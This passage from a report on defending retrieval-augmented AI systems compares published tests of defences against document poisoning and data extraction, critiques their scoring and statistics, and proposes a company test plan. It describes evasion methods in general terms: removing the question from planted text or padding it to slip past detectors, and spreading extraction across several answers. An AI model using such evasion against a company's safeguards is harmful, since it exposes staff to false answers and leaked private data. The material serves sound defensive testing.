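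Traceback also depends on somebody noticing the mistake. An employee who reads that parental leave is two weeks may believe it, because the wrong answer sounds like a correct one. In He's test, the building-regulations system rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. It gave 75% of its answers the top rating while the store was poisoned, but only 62% of those were correct, compared with 91% of top-rated answers when the store was clean.

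Later methods reduce this dependence or make the search more precise. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes TRACE, which finds the words in a planted document that push the model towards a particular answer. It doesn't require the wrong answer in advance, and in the researchers' comparison it detected planted documents better than RAGForensics and took less time. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces a bad answer to the exact characters that caused it. If someone has changed one sentence in a long, otherwise correct page, the company could then restore that sentence and keep the rest. Needle-in-RAG works only after an attack has succeeded, and doesn't block or remove planted text by itself.

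Once these methods find the text, the provenance record helps the company respond. Investigators can use the author and ingestion time to look for other documents from the same account or upload, and the version field to find the last good copy to restore. If the record shows that the page came from an automatic import, the company can fix or disconnect that source. Without a record, the company can delete the planted page but may not know which account to block to prevent another.

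## How far can the published results be trusted?

The published results are fairly good evidence that a defence stops the attack its developers tested. They are much weaker evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who adapts, or in another company's document store. Most of the figures come from the developers, who also chose the attack, the documents and how to count successes. The few independent tests are less favourable. Permission checks are partly an exception, because their guarantee comes from a rule a company can inspect.

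### What 118 papers tested

For their survey of RAG defences, Liu and colleagues had 32 trained annotators record what 118 papers measured, with two annotators per paper. Of these papers, 108 reported that their defence improved protection, nine reported mixed results, and one found that its defence made things worse.

Liu and colleagues attribute this 92% success rate to easy tests. They were highly concerned about 72 papers because these reported single figures without confidence intervals, repeated runs or statistical tests. Only one paper got a good rating for independence, since researchers nearly always test their own defence against attacks they set up themselves. Eleven papers let the attacker ask several questions and adapt each one to the previous answers, while 51 allowed a single question.

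That last count is a little unfair to work on poisoning, because a poisoning attacker adapts by rewriting the planted text and may never query the system. About half of the 47 papers on poisoning and related problems got a good rating for adaptive testing, compared with about a third of the other papers.

The choice of documents also makes the tests easier. The most common collections, Natural Questions (35 papers), HotpotQA (31) and MS MARCO (28), contain public text. The Enron emails, the most common collection of private records, appeared in 12 papers. A low leak rate on encyclopedia articles may only mean that the articles contained little private information.

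### One name for several outcomes

The most common measure in the survey is attack success rate. Liu and colleagues group it with other measures of the system's integrity, and measures from this group appear in 61 of the papers. Depending on the paper, a low rate can mean that the attacker failed to plant a false answer, to get an instruction followed, or to extract personal data. A system with a poisoning success rate of zero could still show salary reviews to users who lack permission to see them.

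Researchers who study the same attack also count successes differently. *DenialRAG* (2026) counts a success whenever the attacker's answer appears in the response, while *Cordon-MAS* (2026) has a language model judge whether the response endorses it. For example, an attacker might plant the answer "two weeks", and the assistant might reply, "You get sixteen weeks. One wiki page says two weeks, but it conflicts with the handbook." Only the first method counts this as a successful attack.

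In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) scored the same saved answers both ways. They tested adapted versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, then combines the keywords that the answers share. The table shows how many attacks succeeded on 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with one planted passage per question.

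| Way of counting | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response contains the attacker's answer | 64 | 42 | 46 |
| Response endorses the attacker's answer | 42 | 20 | 7 |

RobustRAG does slightly better on the first measure, and TrustRAG does much better on the second. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG appeared to have no effect by the first measure, with 60 successful attacks both with and without it, but by the second it cut successful attacks from 35 to 11. Dahal and Xiong read the 40 pairs of answers whose score had changed in that test. They found that TrustRAG had actually prevented 16 attacks from succeeding and caused 6 others to succeed. In most of the remaining cases, the model had mentioned the false answer to question or reject it.

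The judging model isn't fully reliable either. It agreed with human reviewers in 64 of the 69 cases where it gave a definite verdict on endorsement, but it gave no definite verdict in another 26. It did detect that telling the answering model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the number of endorsed false answers on HotpotQA from 35 to 61, a failure that a developer might not expect.

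A defence can also get a low attack success rate by stopping the system from answering correctly. A system that refused every question would have a rate of zero. In *TRIS* (2026), RobustRAG cut the rate on HotpotQA to 1%, but at that setting the system answered only 5% of questions correctly without an attack. *TRIS* attributes this to an aggressive setting and doesn't treat it as typical of RobustRAG.

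### No copying, but nearly half of the facts

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment to show how much the results depend on the choice of measure. They used 192 documents, half from Wikipedia and half scientific papers. People wrote three questions about the facts in each document, and the attacker never saw these questions. The defence removed any run of eight tokens that matched a protected document, even if the formatting differed. The attacker could ask three questions of its own, choosing each one after seeing the previous answer.

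The guard cut copying of 20-token passages to 0%. This follows from its design, since any 20-token copy contains several runs of eight. The share of hidden facts that the attacker recovered from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was very different:

| Questions asked | 20-token copying | Hidden facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 48.3% |

In a test with only one question, the guard would have appeared to protect nearly 97% of the facts. Three questions recovered 60.0% of the facts without the guard, and the guard prevented only about a fifth of that loss. This reduction is uncertain because the figures cover only 40 documents and the confidence intervals overlap.

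The 48.3% isn't a good estimate for a company's files. The attacker recovered 62.7% of the facts from Wikipedia articles but only 24.4% from scientific papers, possibly because the model already knew some of the Wikipedia facts. The experiment does show that a defence can prevent copying without protecting the facts, and that testers can miss this if they stop too early.

The guard also missed some of the copying it was built to stop. It checked each answer separately, so an attacker who requested a document in four pieces could sometimes spread the copying across answers undetected. This happened with 1 of 39 documents on Qwen3-8B and 4 of 52 on another model, Phi-4. Checking the whole conversation stopped all of it.

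### What a zero proves

Many defences have a reported success rate of zero against some attack. How much this proves depends on the number of attempts. If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is approximately 3/n when n is more than about 30. If the true rate were above that limit, n failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

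| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Thornton's attacks on hybrid search, tuned only for embeddings |
| 90 | 3.3% | Arceo and Narsing's injection probes, with the permission gate |
| 300 | 1.0% | Arceo and Narsing's cross-tenant probes, with the gate |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | |

A bound of 1% is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If the true success rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

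The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Dahal and Xiong calculated their confidence intervals by group because their test questions shared planted passages in groups of ten. In the worst case, where all ten questions in a group succeed or fail together, 100 questions count as ten attempts, and the upper bound after 100 failures would be 26% instead of 3%.

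The bound applies only to the attack that produced the zero result. Trials of Thornton's first attack, however many were run, could not have shown how well the later attack would do once it was also tuned for keywords.

A deterministic permission filter is different because its guarantee comes from correct code and labels, not from sampling. A single leak in the 300 probes would have meant that the code or a label was wrong.

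Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that the guarantee depends on labels. With correct labels, their filter blocked every forbidden document. When labels were missing and the filter treated unlabelled documents as open to everyone, 12.5% of the forbidden documents got through. Rejecting unlabelled documents brought this back to zero but slightly lowered answer quality.

Sampling is still useful for checking the labels. If the owners of 300 randomly chosen confidential chunks find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%. But in a store with 10,000 confidential chunks, that allows for up to 100 that the wrong people can read.

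### Which defences held up in independent tests

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks against seven defences built by other researchers. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, one search setup and 100 target questions for each category of attack. The table shows success rates on Natural Questions for PoisonedRAG, a version of the single-document attack CorruptRAG, and an attack that makes the system refuse to answer.

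| Defence | What it does | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | Forced refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 88% | 85% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question | 62% | 83% | 88% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes text that a language model finds improbable | 60% | 89% | 85% |
| Norm filter | Removes embeddings of unusual length | 61% | 89% | 85% |
| InstructRAG | Has the model reason about which passages to trust | 57% | 62% | 7% |
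| AstuteRAG | Compares the passages with the model's own knowledge | 58% | 69% | 8% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately | 31% | 26% | 53% |
| TrustRAG | Removes tight clusters, then uses the model's own knowledge | 5% | 4% | 1% |

TrustRAG was the best defense on this collection, where all 13 attacks had success rates between 0% and 6% against it. The two filters that look for unusual text or embeddings had almost no effect. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG worked well against attacks that force refusals but not against attacks that cause false answers.

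Results from one failed attack, Phantom, suggest how much the defences reduce accuracy when there is no attack. None of Phantom's texts were retrieved on this collection, so the system was in effect answering ordinary questions. It answered 99% correctly without a defence, 98% with InstructRAG, 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG.

Accuracy can fall much further when the model doesn't already know the answers. When Jung and colleagues attacked a system protected by TrustRAG and asked it about invented events, it gave the attacker's answer 23% of the time and the correct one only 9%.

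Zhang and colleagues also found that every attack was less successful when the store held more passages with the correct answer. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with a medium number of added passages and to 3% with a large number. CorruptRAG's success rate fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. A company is more exposed to these attacks on subjects that only one page covers, such as parental leave.

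Two studies from October 2026 retested defences under different conditions. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that look for irregular similarity scores among the retrieved passages. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage, two such detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. With five planted passages, they caught none of 96. The search returned only five passages, so there may have been few genuine ones to compare the planted ones with. TrustRAG's clustering has the opposite weakness, so a test with only one number of planted passages could greatly overstate or understate how well either approach works.

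In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) suspected that many detectors were recognising a quirk of the test data. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question verbatim at the start of every planted passage. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, 8 demonstrably used passages containing the question, and 5 used planted text that could be recognised by its length or repetition. For 6 others, Kumar and Sahaym couldn't determine how the researchers had built the text.

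They then deleted only the question from the original PoisonedRAG passages. The search still retrieved 93% of the passages, but the share missed by RAGuard, a filter that looks for improbable text and unusual similarity to the question, rose from 19% to 76%. In another test, they padded planted medical texts with shuffled, meaningless words to match the length of genuine ones. TrustRAG's clustering stage caught all the unpadded texts but missed 83% of the padded ones.

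The AUC of Kumar and Sahaym's own detector did not reflect how badly it failed on padded texts. The AUC was 0.953, so the detector still ranked most planted texts as more suspicious than genuine ones. But the scores had shifted, and at its normal threshold it missed 98.6% of the padded texts. With a new threshold that flagged 5% of genuine texts, it missed 32.1%.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false positive rate at the threshold the defence used. When Kumar and Sahaym measured this rate for their versions of several defences, TrustRAG's clustering stage removed 24% of genuine passages, ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check removed 42%, and an outlier detector set to flag 1% flagged 10%.

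TrustRAG therefore has the best record in independent tests, but its success depends on what the model already knows and how the attacker writes the planted text. None of these three studies tested permission filters, hybrid search or a list of approved documents. Xu and colleagues found no shared set of tests that could compare any given defences, so a company has to run its own tests.

### A test plan for the four defences

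A company can run these tests on a copy of its store, using harmless invented facts and a few hundred real questions that the language model can't answer without the documents. For the three defences against poisoning, the tester can save four answers to each question, as Dahal and Xiong did, with the defence on and off, both with and without planted text. Comparing the answers shows which attacks the defence prevents, which succeed only when it is on, and how it changes answers when no text has been planted.

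Comparing the answers question by question also makes small tests more informative. Suppose that in a test of 100 attacks, a defence stops 10 that had succeeded without it, lets through 2 that had failed, and leaves the other 88 results unchanged. If the defence made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur only about 4% of the time. A person should read every answer whose result changed, since automatic scoring is least reliable for those answers.

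| | Permission checks | Embedding monitoring | Hybrid search | Provenance metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | A user with an ordinary account | A contributor who plants hubs and single-question documents; an intruder who alters embeddings | A contributor who tunes text for embeddings | A contributor without approval; an intruder who edits stored chunks |
| **Measure** | Forbidden chunks that reach the prompt | Share of planted items found within the alert budget | Planted chunks in the top k, and false answers | Planted or altered chunks that reach the prompt, and false answers |
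| **Baseline** | The same questions with the filter off | The same attack with no monitor | Semantic search alone and keyword search alone | The same system with no labels or approved list |
| **Adaptive variant** | Follow-up questions, a modified client, and missing or outdated labels | Text rewritten after seeing the detector's scores | Text that also uses the question's words | A stolen approved account, or an old chunk with a valid signature |
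| **Cost on ordinary queries** | Recall compared with an exact scan of permitted chunks; delay | False alarms per day; useful documents removed | Share of questions whose correct chunk reaches the top k | Genuine documents delayed or excluded; needless refusals |

The tester can test permission checks by adding fake confidential documents, each containing a unique phrase, and searching the recorded prompts for those phrases. Questions that don't retrieve these documents with the filter off can't show whether the filter works. The tester should also try every other route into the prompt, including the cache, the conversation history and any knowledge graph.

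Before the company looks at the results of an embedding monitoring test, it should decide how many alerts its staff can review. The planted documents should be about as long as genuine ones, and some shouldn't contain the target question. Otherwise, the monitor may score well by detecting a quirk of the test. The tester should plant one document for some questions and five for others.

Thornton didn't make the most important comparison for **hybrid search**. The tester should run the attack tuned for both embeddings and keywords against semantic search alone and against hybrid search, in the same store. Testing a simpler attack, with two to four words guessed from each question, would show what a contributor could do without special software.

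For **provenance metadata**, the tester can shuffle the trust ratings among the passages as a placebo. If the shuffled ratings reduce attacks as much as the real ones, the model is probably just relying less on every passage. The tester should also give a colleague a false answer and time how long the colleague takes to trace it to the source document and the account that uploaded it.

For every test, the company should record the details that Xu and colleagues recommend, including the attacker's knowledge and access, the number of planted documents, whether the attacker adapted, the delay, and the statistical uncertainty. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a better result next year comes from a stronger defense or an easier test.

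The company should run the attacks with all its defences on, because multiplying the defences' separate miss rates can understate how many attacks get through. If two defences each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if the same attacks get past both. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a system with three layers of defence that cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1%. The paper also reports that adaptive attacks exposed the system's limits, and that layers can fail together when they rely on the same retrieved evidence.
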